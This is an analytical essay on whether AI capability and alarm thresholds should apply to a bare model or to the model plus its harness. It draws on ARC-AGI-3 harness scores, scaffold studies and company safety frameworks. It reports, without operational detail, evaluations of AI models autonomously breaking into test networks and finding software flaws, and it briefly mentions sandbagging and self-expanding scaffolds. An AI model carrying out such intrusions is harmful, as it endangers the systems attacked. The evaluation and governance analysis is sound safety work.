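When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the provider designed, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

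| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points on the Standard harness and less than one on the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Adapter than in its best Standard run. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so small differences within a column mean little. The Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level, costing roughly $17,000 to $23,000 a run, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 on the Standard harness.

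Oddly, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. In that case, the 61.5-point gap between the harnesses in the bottom row can't be due to retained reasoning and is probably due to how they treat old turns.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third setting, using PRO-LONG, a harness from the team that built the Duke harness. PRO-LONG gives the model a sandbox where it can write and run code. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize credits these runs to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratchpad.

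That is a reasonable way to keep the comparison with people fair. But the same argument counts against the Standard harness, because it discards the model's reasoning after each move, while the human testers could remember theirs.

### Losing something that can't be looked up again

The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from Astra's two scores which difference matters. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tried to separate them, starting with an artificial task. A model sees a fact early in an episode and needs it much later to pick the right answer from ten options. It can look the fact up again in only some episodes.

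With the whole history available, a small OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, was right in all 200 episodes of each kind. With a harness that dropped the oldest turns, it was still right in all 200 episodes where it could look the fact up, which it did. Where it couldn't, it was right in 15 of 200, about as often as by guessing. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same contrast, with 200 correct out of 200 and 0 out of 200. (It scored zero rather than 10% because it chose no answer when it had lost the fact.)

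Lencevicius says the failures are expected, because he built the task so that the harness would remove the fact. But the same deletion did not reduce success when the model could recover what it had lost, so whether a memory limit hides a capability depends on the task. A coding agent can reopen a file it has forgotten, but a model playing a game cannot look up a rule it worked out by reasoning once the harness has deleted that reasoning.

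Lencevicius then ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public ARC-AGI-3 games, changing the harness one step at a time:

| Harness | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 9.2 |
| Standard, but summarising old turns instead of dropping them | 63.1 |
| The same, without the prompt's invitation to take notes | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter (summaries and retained reasoning, no invitation) | 71.8 |

Summaries alone recovered 86% of the gap between the two official harnesses. If this result holds up, ARC Prize could close most of the gap with a summary step that works for any provider's model, without using features private to each company.

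The estimate that retained reasoning accounts for 57% of the gap may not be reliable. Lencevicius counted one run per game and harness, and picked games on which the Adapter was already known to help. Two Standard runs of the same game scored 58 and 18. Replacing the run he counted on one game with another run of that game lowers the estimate to 35%.

Lencevicius also looked at ARC Prize's published runs of the same model on all 25 public games. On the first two levels, Gemini cleared 39 of the 47 it reached with the Standard harness and 47 of 50 with the Adapter. From level four on, it cleared 15 of 26 with the Standard harness and 63 of 75 with the Adapter. The gap is wider on the later levels, as one would expect if forgetting does more damage late in a game, but he warns that the figures largely restate where each run stopped.

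### Near-perfect scores from outside harnesses

Outside developers have also reported almost perfect results with Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% officially. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that draws on PRO-LONG and keeps the game history in an external log, from which the model retrieves what it needs. TNW mentions an Nvidia harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level.

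Vendors made these claims about products they want people to use. The Strands Agents result covers 25 games, the number in the public set, and outsiders can't freely run the semi-private games. The claim that Opus 5 went "from 30.2%" to clearing every level therefore probably compares results on two different sets of games. A player can also clear every level inefficiently and score below 100%.

The claims are still believable, since Opus 5 also scored 100 on public games in Lehmann and Vahdati's Tycho scaffold. They are good evidence that Opus 5 can play the public games with code and an external memory, but weak evidence about games that a harness's builder has never seen, which are the games ARC Prize's rule is meant to protect.

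### Whether the Standard harness stayed the same

ARC-AGI-3 changed slightly during 2026, which complicates comparisons between models tested at different times. According to the *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), on 14 April ARC Prize changed the human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player, which made high scores easier to get. The cap on each level rose from 100% to 115% of human efficiency, and fifteen games got new versions. These changes made little difference to the models of the time, which still scored below 1% in the launch paper's revision of 20 April.

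The prompt changed as well. In April it told the model that "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", which made notes possible without suggesting them. By 21 September the Standard prompt had a sentence explicitly inviting notes, which begins "Include any context you want to carry forward in your reply". When Lencevicius removed that sentence, Gemini's mean score fell by 27 points. In his artificial task, adding it to the harness that dropped old turns raised the success rate from 7.5% to 28.5%.

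Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW, which had made the same mistake, calls Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8% the like-for-like comparison. That is certainly a better comparison, but if ARC Prize added the invitation after testing Sol in July, Astra had a small advantage there too. The invitation is only one sentence, so it is unlikely to account for the 55-point difference.

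### "Alarm if a model passes 85%"

Suppose somebody wrote in March 2026, "I will be alarmed if a model passes 85% on ARC-AGI-3." This criterion looks precise because it has a named test and a number. It is also demanding, since OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score | Over 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
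| None | Replay of human moves | Public | 100% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None, official test | Semi-private | 0.50% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Duke | One public game | 97.1% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's two settings | Public | 38.3% | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official test | Semi-private | 30.2% | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | Strands Agents (vendor claim) | 25 games | 99.95% | Yes |
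| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% | Yes |

Some of these results are easy to set aside: the replay harness has no model in it, the Duke result covers one game, and the result for Opus 5 in Strands Agents' harness appears to come from the public games. That leaves Astra, for which ARC Prize reported scores both above the threshold and well below it on the same day.

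By the usual tests of attribution, Astra's success is due at least as much to the model as to the Provider Adapter. The Adapter contains no strategies for the games, and weaker models don't get near 85% with similar help. Sol reached 38.3% with the same two kinds of setting, and Gemini 3.8 Flash won only nine of the 25 public games on the Adapter.

TNW objects that "the thing on sale is a model", while an assembled system scored 99.9%. This distinction matters less than it seems to, because the same article says that the Adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, so a customer who buys access to Astra through OpenAI's API can switch them on.

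So the criterion as written was met in September, because a model passed 85% and the wording didn't exclude ordinary memory settings. Its author may have meant the Standard harness, which would have been sensible. That harness tests whether a model can win while relying on its own written notes, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to. But she needed to specify the harness in March. If she adds it after seeing both scores, readers can't tell whether she is clarifying the criterion or making an excuse.

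### A changed test or a clearer one

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and says they serve different purposes. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features built for it.

This was arguably a change in the test. In March, ARC Prize said the official leaderboard would use no harness and would run every model under the same prompt. By September, the leaderboard included a harness with different features for each provider, and its headline results rose as a result. The testing policy also caps each semi-private run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than that.

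It is more accurate, though, to say that ARC Prize clarified a rule that had combined two restrictions. "No harness" had meant no strategies prepared for these games and no memory beyond a record of grids and visible replies. Most of the reasons given in March concern prepared strategies. A replay of human moves is a good reason to ban those strategies, but it has no bearing on whether a model may keep its own reasoning. The wish for comparable scores does support a common interface, which the Standard harness still provides. The launch paper also defined beating the benchmark as an AI system matching human efficiency on private games that it sees for the first time. That definition doesn't specify a harness, and Astra's run on the Provider Adapter appears to meet it.

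Events have also gone largely as ARC Prize predicted. The Duke team mainly had to build memory management outside the model. OpenAI now offers retained reasoning and compaction as settings, and says that it trains its models to work with them. Astra also does some of the scaffold's work itself. On the Standard harness, it invented a shorthand for its notes, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of moves. In the PRO-LONG sandbox, it wrote game-specific programs that a human engineer might once have put into the scaffold.

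This means that what counts as "the model alone" can change even on a fixed harness. The launch paper acknowledges that a model may be using tools behind its provider's interface, where ARC Prize can't see them. A provider that moved compaction behind its interface and ran it automatically could raise its Standard score without changing the model's weights, and someone applying the 85% criterion strictly would have no way of knowing.

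ARC Prize's *Results* page lists a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each release without naming the harness. The score for GPT-6 is 99.95%, which matches the Provider Adapter run. By 20 November 2026 the page also listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Anyone whose criterion specified the Standard harness can't tell from that list whether these models have met it.

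## Whether the criterion should name the model or the system

ARC Prize could publish two scores for GPT-6 Astra and let readers choose between them, but whoever writes an alarm criterion has to choose beforehand what it will name. There are three main options. The criterion could name the bare model, run through the same minimal interface as every other model. It could name the best available system, meaning the model inside the best scaffold anyone has. Or it could name the model plus realistic help, meaning whatever specified people could add to the model with the skills, money and time they have.

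### The bare model

If every model gets the same plain interface, a difference between two scores ought to come from the models. Scaffolds make the comparison harder. *CurveShift* (2026) examines how much of the recent progress on hard tasks is due to models, and finds that agent benchmark results aren't enough to tell, because engineers almost never run new models in old scaffolds. In the hardest group of tasks, only one newer model shares a scaffold with the older models, and its developers hadn't trained it for reasoning. LiveCodeBench, a programming test without a scaffold, does allow the comparison, and its results suggest that at least part of the progress comes from the models. Nobody can now run the missing tests, because companies no longer offer the older frontier models. A score without a scaffold is therefore worth recording while a model is still available, even for people who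 care more about systems.

Testing a model without a scaffold also keeps other people's ingenuity out of its score, which is why ARC Prize initially kept harnesses off its official leaderboard. The model gets no credit for benchmark-specific rules like those in the scaffolds of *AI4AI at Test-Time*.

Success by a bare model is better evidence that an ability is general and will carry over to new work, because nobody prepared help for the task. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) imagines two systems that both score 80% at recalling facts. One keeps the facts in its input, and its score falls to 20% when testers remove that text and come back a day later. The other looks facts up in documents, and does worse but still reasonably well without them. Only a test without the help can distinguish the two systems.

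Finally, companies often release the model alone. When they publish weights, users have to supply their own scaffolds. The weights also stay the same, whereas a harness may change every week, so a criterion about the bare model keeps referring to the same thing.

The best objection is that a fixed interface can suit one model and handicap another. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested three models on 100 software repairs, twice in each of three harnesses. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one retried failed tool calls and compressed old material. The full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

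| Success rate | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model came first in one of the harnesses, so the best model differed from harness to harness. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

However, Zhang and colleagues chose these models because they were close on a leaderboard, which partly explains the small differences between them. Kimi's lead in the middle column is one extra success in 200 runs. The grid is good evidence that better harnesses raise scores, since every model gained between 8.5 and 13 points, but it is weaker evidence that the ranking changes.

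They cite larger gaps from another leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 68% of a set of software faults in SWE-Agent, a scaffold designed for such work, and 34% in a generalist scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. The gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points, so the generalist scaffold didn't affect all models equally. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds and found that the choice of scaffold affected Inkling differently from the other two models. Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in a scaffold called Pi than in the other two scaffolds. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did notably better in their makers' own coding tools than in a minimal common scaffold, where they made far fewer tool calls.

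The effect isn't universal. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on investment-banking work in three open-source harnesses, and the choice of harness had a modest effect on quality but a large one on running time. A tester can find out whether the interface matters by trying two or three equally plain ones. If the model succeeds in any of them, that success should count, because none of the interfaces contained help with the task. A result from only one interface is what *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a claim about a testing configuration, not yet about the model.

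### The best available system

The harms people worry about come from systems. A hospital that loses its patient records to an automated attack has the same problem whether the model planned the attack alone or needed a well-designed harness to stay on task. The hospital also has no control over whether the attackers use a harness.

There is also a theoretical reason to treat the system as its own unit. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) considers harnesses that call a fixed model repeatedly, keep a record, and choose each query based on earlier answers. It proves that a model able to carry out each step may still be unable to represent the whole computation. In such a case, no prompt would get the model to do the task in one call. The proof doesn't show how often this happens with real models and tasks, but it undermines the assumption that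 a scaffold can only reveal what one call to the model could already have done.

The main objection is that with enough engineering, almost any model can become part of a capable system, so the alarm stops being a measure of progress in AI. *HarnessX* (2026) gives this some support. It had Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly revise the harnesses of three other models. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B gained 44.0 points, GPT-5.4 gained 20.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2. The models that started lowest gained the most. A small model also completed a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi after engineers divided the work into single moves.

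An alarm could therefore go off because someone combined an old model with new software. This is a serious fault if the alarm is meant to measure progress in models, but not if it is meant to warn of danger. An old model may even be more dangerous than a new one, because more people already have it.

"Almost any model" is also too strong. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiments, good scaffolds written by GPT-5.6 Sol didn't improve the play of two weaker models. Strong models can also stop benefiting from scaffold changes. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, *HarnessX* found no improvement for GPT-5.4, because the changes needed to fix some of its failures conflicted with those needed to fix others.

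### Booz Allen's ranking and its warning

The consulting firm Booz Allen has made the most prominent recent case for naming the system, in a report that ranks bare models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced the Cyber Weapon Index, which scores models as attackers. The firm tested 18 models, nine American and nine Chinese. Each controlled a real computer and issued commands one at a time, with no menu of tools and no supporting software. (They were not bare in the strictest sense, since something had to run their commands and return the results.)

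A model's score is the average of two parts:

- The vulnerability score measures whether it can find flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source code. One flaw had been planted in a small program, and the other was a real, previously unseen flaw in a large library.
- The intrusion score measures how far it gets in breaking into a company-style test network, from scanning it to taking full administrative control. The model tries this both with and without a stolen employee's login, and scorers check its progress against the network's own logs.

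| | Vulnerability score | Intrusion score | Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | 1 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | 15 |

The firm then paired "Claude Sonnet" with an attack harness that supplied tools, memory and feedback, and said the combination rivalled Mythos. It concluded that organisations should assess the full AI system, not the model alone.

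If this is right, a score of 13 without the harness is dangerously reassuring. But the report gives no score for the run with the harness. It doesn't describe the harness in detail or say which Sonnet it tested, although Sonnet 5 is the only one in the ranking. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* infers that the harness closed a gap of 67 points. That is doubtful, because Sonnet 5 scored zero on vulnerabilities, so even 100 for intrusion would have given it an index of only 50. For the index to reach 80, the harness would also have had to make the model good at finding vulnerabilities. Elsewhere the report says that simple supporting software closed the gap to full network takeover for less capable models, so "rivalled" probably refers to the intrusion.

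The report also doesn't say how Mythos would have done with the same harness. Comparing Mythos without a harness to Sonnet with one shows that a harness can make up for a weaker model, but not that the choice of model stops mattering once both have one. Booz Allen acknowledges that nobody yet knows what open-weight or Chinese models could do with optimised harnesses, though it says its results strongly suggest that fully capable combinations exist. The security practitioner Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, points out that the firm hasn't published costs, and these might put off real attackers.

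Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in warning that cheap models become dangerous with cheap software. Alongside the report, it launched Vellox Labs Guile, which, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*, plants false signals in a network to lead an attacker's AI away from the real systems. The firm says that coordinated measures of this kind cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests, but The Next Web notes that nobody has independently verified the figure. The warning may still be true, and the effect it describes fits with other evidence about harnesses, but the report's result is weak evidence because it comes without a score.

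The ranking changed quickly. According to Sanabria, less than a week later GPT-6 Astra became the second model after Mythos to take control of the network reliably, while three others did so occasionally. Booz Allen's updates page, *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), covered 30 models by 28 October. Claude Opus 5 had taken first place, three models had reached what the firm calls the autonomous frontier, and the best Chinese intrusion score had risen from 47 to 70. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack where the firm lacked special access, so a low intrusion score may reflect refusal rather than inability.

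All these models were still tested without scaffolding, although the firm argues that the system is the unit of risk. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because the fixed set-up lets readers compare October's results with September's. However, it doesn't show which of the 30 models would be safe if someone used them with a good harness.

### The model plus realistic help

Unlike someone studying today's systems, a developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider systems that don't exist yet. The people who get the model will build them, though only within their means, so the criterion can describe those people, for example as a criminal group of five programmers with $50,000 and six months. One way to test such a criterion is Redwood Research's human-bounding elicitation, which uses a test team at least as capable as the people of concern.

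Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave similar advice when scaffolds were much cruder. They recommended that evaluators test a model with the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound on what it could do. They also suggested a safety buffer, with protective measures starting at a capability level below the dangerous one.

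Somebody has to forecast how much a scaffold will help, and the evidence offers no simple rule for doing so. In *HarnessX*, weaker models tended to gain more from better harnesses, but *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* finds that sensitivity to the scaffold doesn't shrink as models improve. Claude Opus solved 56% of a set of moderately hard tasks in its worst scaffold and 84% in its best. A change of scaffold that helped both the smallest and largest Anthropic models in the study didn't help two frontier models from other companies, so a forecast based on the Anthropic results might have been badly wrong for the other two.

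Anyone could use this freedom to reach the verdict they wanted, by assuming very clever criminals or very dull ones. But the other two units have the same problem when the decision concerns the future. A developer who releases a model because it fails on its own is in effect predicting that nobody will add anything useful to it, and one who releases it because today's best system fails is predicting that nobody will improve on that system. Both predictions are very likely to be wrong, and because nobody states them, nobody checks them afterwards. If the prediction is explicit, critics can at least dispute it.

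### What the alarm is for

Zhang and colleagues respond to the objection that separating the model from its harness is artificial because people always deploy both. They agree that people do this, but reply that an evaluation meant to compare models has to isolate what the model contributes. The same reply applies to alarms. Whether a criterion should name the model or the system depends on what its author wants to find out.

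Take the criterion about an AI that completes a month-long research project without human help. Suppose that testers set twenty such projects, and that the alarm should go off at ten successes. These results are invented:

| Purpose of the alarm | Unit | Successes | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging progress towards general intelligence | Model in a fixed, plain interface | 1 of 20 | No |
| Judging present danger | Best system now in use | 7 of 20 | No |
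| Deciding on a release | Model plus a year's work by a skilled outside team | 12 of 20 (forecast) | Yes |

Someone judging progress towards general intelligence wants to know whether the ability would carry over to other work, so the model should be tested without help prepared for research projects. A model with no tools can't run experiments, so it would need a command line, as Booz Allen's attackers had. A general-purpose scaffold is a harder case, but there is little reason to exclude one that, unchanged, also lets the model do accounts, plan a building and learn new games. General intelligence might turn out to belong to the model and scaffold together, and ARC Prize itself defines the goal as a system's ability to learn any skill a human can. The test should still exclude anything written for the tasks being judged.

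Someone worried about a present danger, such as companies using AI to speed up AI research beyond anyone's control, should look at the best system those companies run. A scaffold full of research strategies counts here, because the projects get done whether the strategies come from the scaffold or the model. If engineers got last year's model to finish fifteen projects with a new scaffold, that should count as a warning of present danger, but not as a sign of progress in models.

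The release decision needs the forecast because the developer has to act before the danger arrives. A release criterion should therefore raise an alarm earlier than a criterion about present danger. In the table, the release decision is the only purpose that raises one, even though no existing system has reached ten successes.

A person with more than one of these purposes needs more than one criterion, because the answer to one question can be wrong for another. For example, a hospital would be mistaken to conclude from Sonnet 5's 15th place that the model posed no threat to it.

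### How a verdict on fixed weights expires

A scaffold can improve long after training has ended, so even a careful verdict on a model holds only for a time. Davidson and colleagues proposed a way to express how much such improvements are worth, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that developers trained a model with an amount of computing *C*, and that an enhancement then raises its performance. If an ordinary model without the enhancement would have needed *C*′ to perform equally well, the gain is

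*C*′ / *C*

Their clearest example concerns mathematical word problems. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second copy, trained to spot correct answers, picked the one to submit. Together they beat a version with 175 billion parameters that answered directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. Training the second copy added only about 0.05% to the original training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

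So an enhancement that many organisations can afford could improve a model as much as a training run that few can. Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark. But a gain on one kind of task is weak evidence of a gain on others. Toolformer, a model trained to use tools such as a calculator, had a gain above 20 in mathematics and factual knowledge and none in translation. Davidson and colleagues also took their numbers from other people's papers, which may have featured the benchmarks where the enhancements did best.

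For agents, the measure is often meaningless. No amount of training compute lets a model run a laboratory experiment without something to carry out its instructions, so there is no finite *C*′ to put in the formula. The same is true of most month-long research projects.

More recent studies therefore usually report points on a benchmark. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents, gives scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software repairs that range from 33.6% in one harness to 53.6% in another. That 20-point range is almost as large as the 24.2 points gained by replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in a third harness, which raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. But someone who had already tested the older model in that third harness would have gained only 4.6 points by switching to the best one. Anthropic also released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some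 of the 20-point difference may come from different weights.

Zhang and colleagues collected two results on Terminal-Bench 2 from deliberate improvements to the harness around a fixed model. One set of improvements raised the score from 52.8% to 66.5%. The other, made by automated revision, raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0%. Together with the 4.6 points, these results suggest that work after a reasonably good first test might add roughly 5 to 15 points. This range is probably biased upwards, because people publish the revisions that worked. The gain could be much larger after a poor first test.

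Even a rough range helps to set a safety buffer. If a system that succeeds at 50% of its projects would be dangerous, and later scaffolds might add 15 percentage points, the developer should start protective measures when its own tests reach 35%. A developer that tested with a careless scaffold would need a wider buffer, which gives it a practical reason to elicit well.

The verdict also needs an expiry date, or an event that triggers a new test. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that developers reassess models mainly after further training, and so may miss gains from new software around unchanged weights. It recommends monitoring whether a scaffold has begun to expand itself, because a system that writes its own tools could gain capabilities after its last test without further training.

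A developer's options when a verdict expires depend on how it released the model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can watch how customers use it, retest it, and restrict or withdraw it. A developer can't recall open weights. According to Booz Allen's October update, GLM-5.3-Flash can already carry out attacks from a user's own computer without a provider monitoring it. Scaffolds for such models also keep improving. *Mingbird* (2026) presents a harness meant to let open models with only 2 or 4 billion parameters complete real tasks on an ordinary Windows machine.

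A developer that publishes weights therefore has to forecast what the model could do with many years of help from anyone. It could reduce the guesswork by first offering the model through its own servers, and publishing the weights only after outside engineers have spent a year building scaffolds for it. The developer would then measure the effect of the first year of help instead of forecasting it, while it could still withdraw the model.

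## How existing thresholds treat scaffolds and elicitation

People who write thresholds for companies and governments also have to decide whether those thresholds apply to the model or the system, and many use the two words interchangeably. The companies' choices have spread to governments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

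### OpenAI and the best available scaffold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical level in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development too. What has to reach the level changes from line to line:

- High in biology concerns the help that "the model" gives a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021.
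- One route to Critical in biology is a model that people can connect to tools and equipment, so that it makes a biological threat without human intervention.
- The first route to Critical in cybersecurity is "a tool-augmented model" that finds unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and writes working exploits for them. The second route is a "model" that carries out a novel attack when given only a broad goal.
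- Critical in self-improvement means either a superhuman research agent or a result: for several months, OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

Nobody can dismiss a success under the first cyber route by crediting the tools, because the threshold includes them. That objection is even weaker against the test of OpenAI's own pace, which measures how fast better models arrive, regardless of what produced them. It is stronger against the second cyber route, where a sceptic could argue that "model" means a model without tools, since OpenAI wrote "tool-augmented model" a few words earlier.

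How thresholds treat scaffolds and elicitation depends mostly on the testing rules. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of the AI model. Testers therefore use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that rarely refuses. They may also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights.

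OpenAI also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because scaffolds keep improving. Yet its reviewers may clear a model when its scores on automated tests stay below "indicative thresholds" chosen in advance. A lower bound alone isn't enough to clear a model, and OpenAI promises only to take the uncertainty into account.

A new scaffold can reopen the question of whether a model has a capability. OpenAI applies its framework to significant new features on an existing model and to any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI staff use it. This matters because products change faster than model weights. OpenAI updated the harness of its coding agent Codex when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card (the safety document published with a model) about "dots",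 always-on agents that run on Astra.

OpenAI judges the results itself. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews them and makes a recommendation, senior leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Outside testers take part when OpenAI thinks a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available.

The framework may soon change. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise it to better reflect future models and the environments they operate in. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each stage from training to release.

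### Anthropic and the team around the model

Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the thresholds are part of recommendations to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Most of the thresholds concern "AI systems".

The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons also describes who is using the system. It is met if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind something like a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Attributing a dangerous result to the scaffold rather than the model is a weak objection here, because such a team could build any scaffold it can afford.

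Two different findings can trigger the threshold for automated research:

1. Anthropic's models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
2. AI progress runs at double its previous pace, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the pace, they would make two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

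The second finding requires deciding how much of the acceleration came from automation and how much from other causes, such as a larger staff. It doesn't require dividing automation's share between a model and its scaffold. In July, Anthropic also clarified that it would not count a case where AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. AI could therefore be doing much of the research at a company whose progress looked ordinary, without crossing this part of the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

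Anthropic's policy has become less demanding about elicitation over time. The methodology in the first version, from 2023, included spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below the danger level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced those numbers with general duties to match the effort expected of potential adversaries and to estimate informally what further research would add. It argued that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet calculate the right buffer. Both arguments are reasonable, but the current policy omits those duties too. Anthropic now promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk and leaves the choice of tests open. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Anthropic among seven companies whose policies cover capability elicitation, which now makes its policy look more specific than it is.

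Under the policy, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months covering all the models it has released, so verdicts on old models at least come up for discussion again. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement. The board and an independent trust must also approve it if the argument relies heavily on the risks that other companies already pose.

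External review is compulsory only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic itself has judged past the research threshold. If weak elicitation led Anthropic to wrongly place a model below that threshold, no outsider would have to check the result. The trust can still order a review, which is a real safeguard if it has some reason to be suspicious.

### Google DeepMind, Europe and the American states

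Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies its capability levels to "frontier AI models". In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind explained that its testers try to give a model suitable scaffolding so that they also assess the systems people are likely to build with it. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes early-warning evaluations and says that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the 2026 update an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

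The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets the most detailed requirements for elicitation. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to the chapter commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and sandbagging, through adjustments to scaffolding, tools and test-time compute, among other things. Testers must at least match the elicitation that realistic misusers could achieve, and the scaffolds and tools that the model is likely to have in ordinary use. Developers must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for gains made after the assessment. The code still assesses the model, but because it requires testers to use realistic scaffolds, a sceptic can hardly dismiss a capability by attributing it to the scaffold.

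California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it doesn't set those thresholds or prescribe any elicitation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute cutoff, and amendments have brought it close to California's law.

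A threshold based on training computation does not account for scaffolds, so a small model in an excellent scaffold stays outside both laws, no matter how much damage the two could do together. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, however, includes a frontier model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A model can do that only through software that runs its commands, so a court would presumably have to consider that software too.

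These laws rely on the companies for the actual thresholds. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the European code, and said that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation.

| Text | Unit named | Elicitation required | Later improvements | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly "the model"; also a tool-augmented model and an agent | Best available scaffolds, top settings, few refusals | Results count as a lower bound; major new agents and features get a new review | Company leaders, with board oversight |
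| Anthropic | Mostly "AI systems"; "our models" for replacing research staff | Nothing specific | New risk report every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes board and trust |
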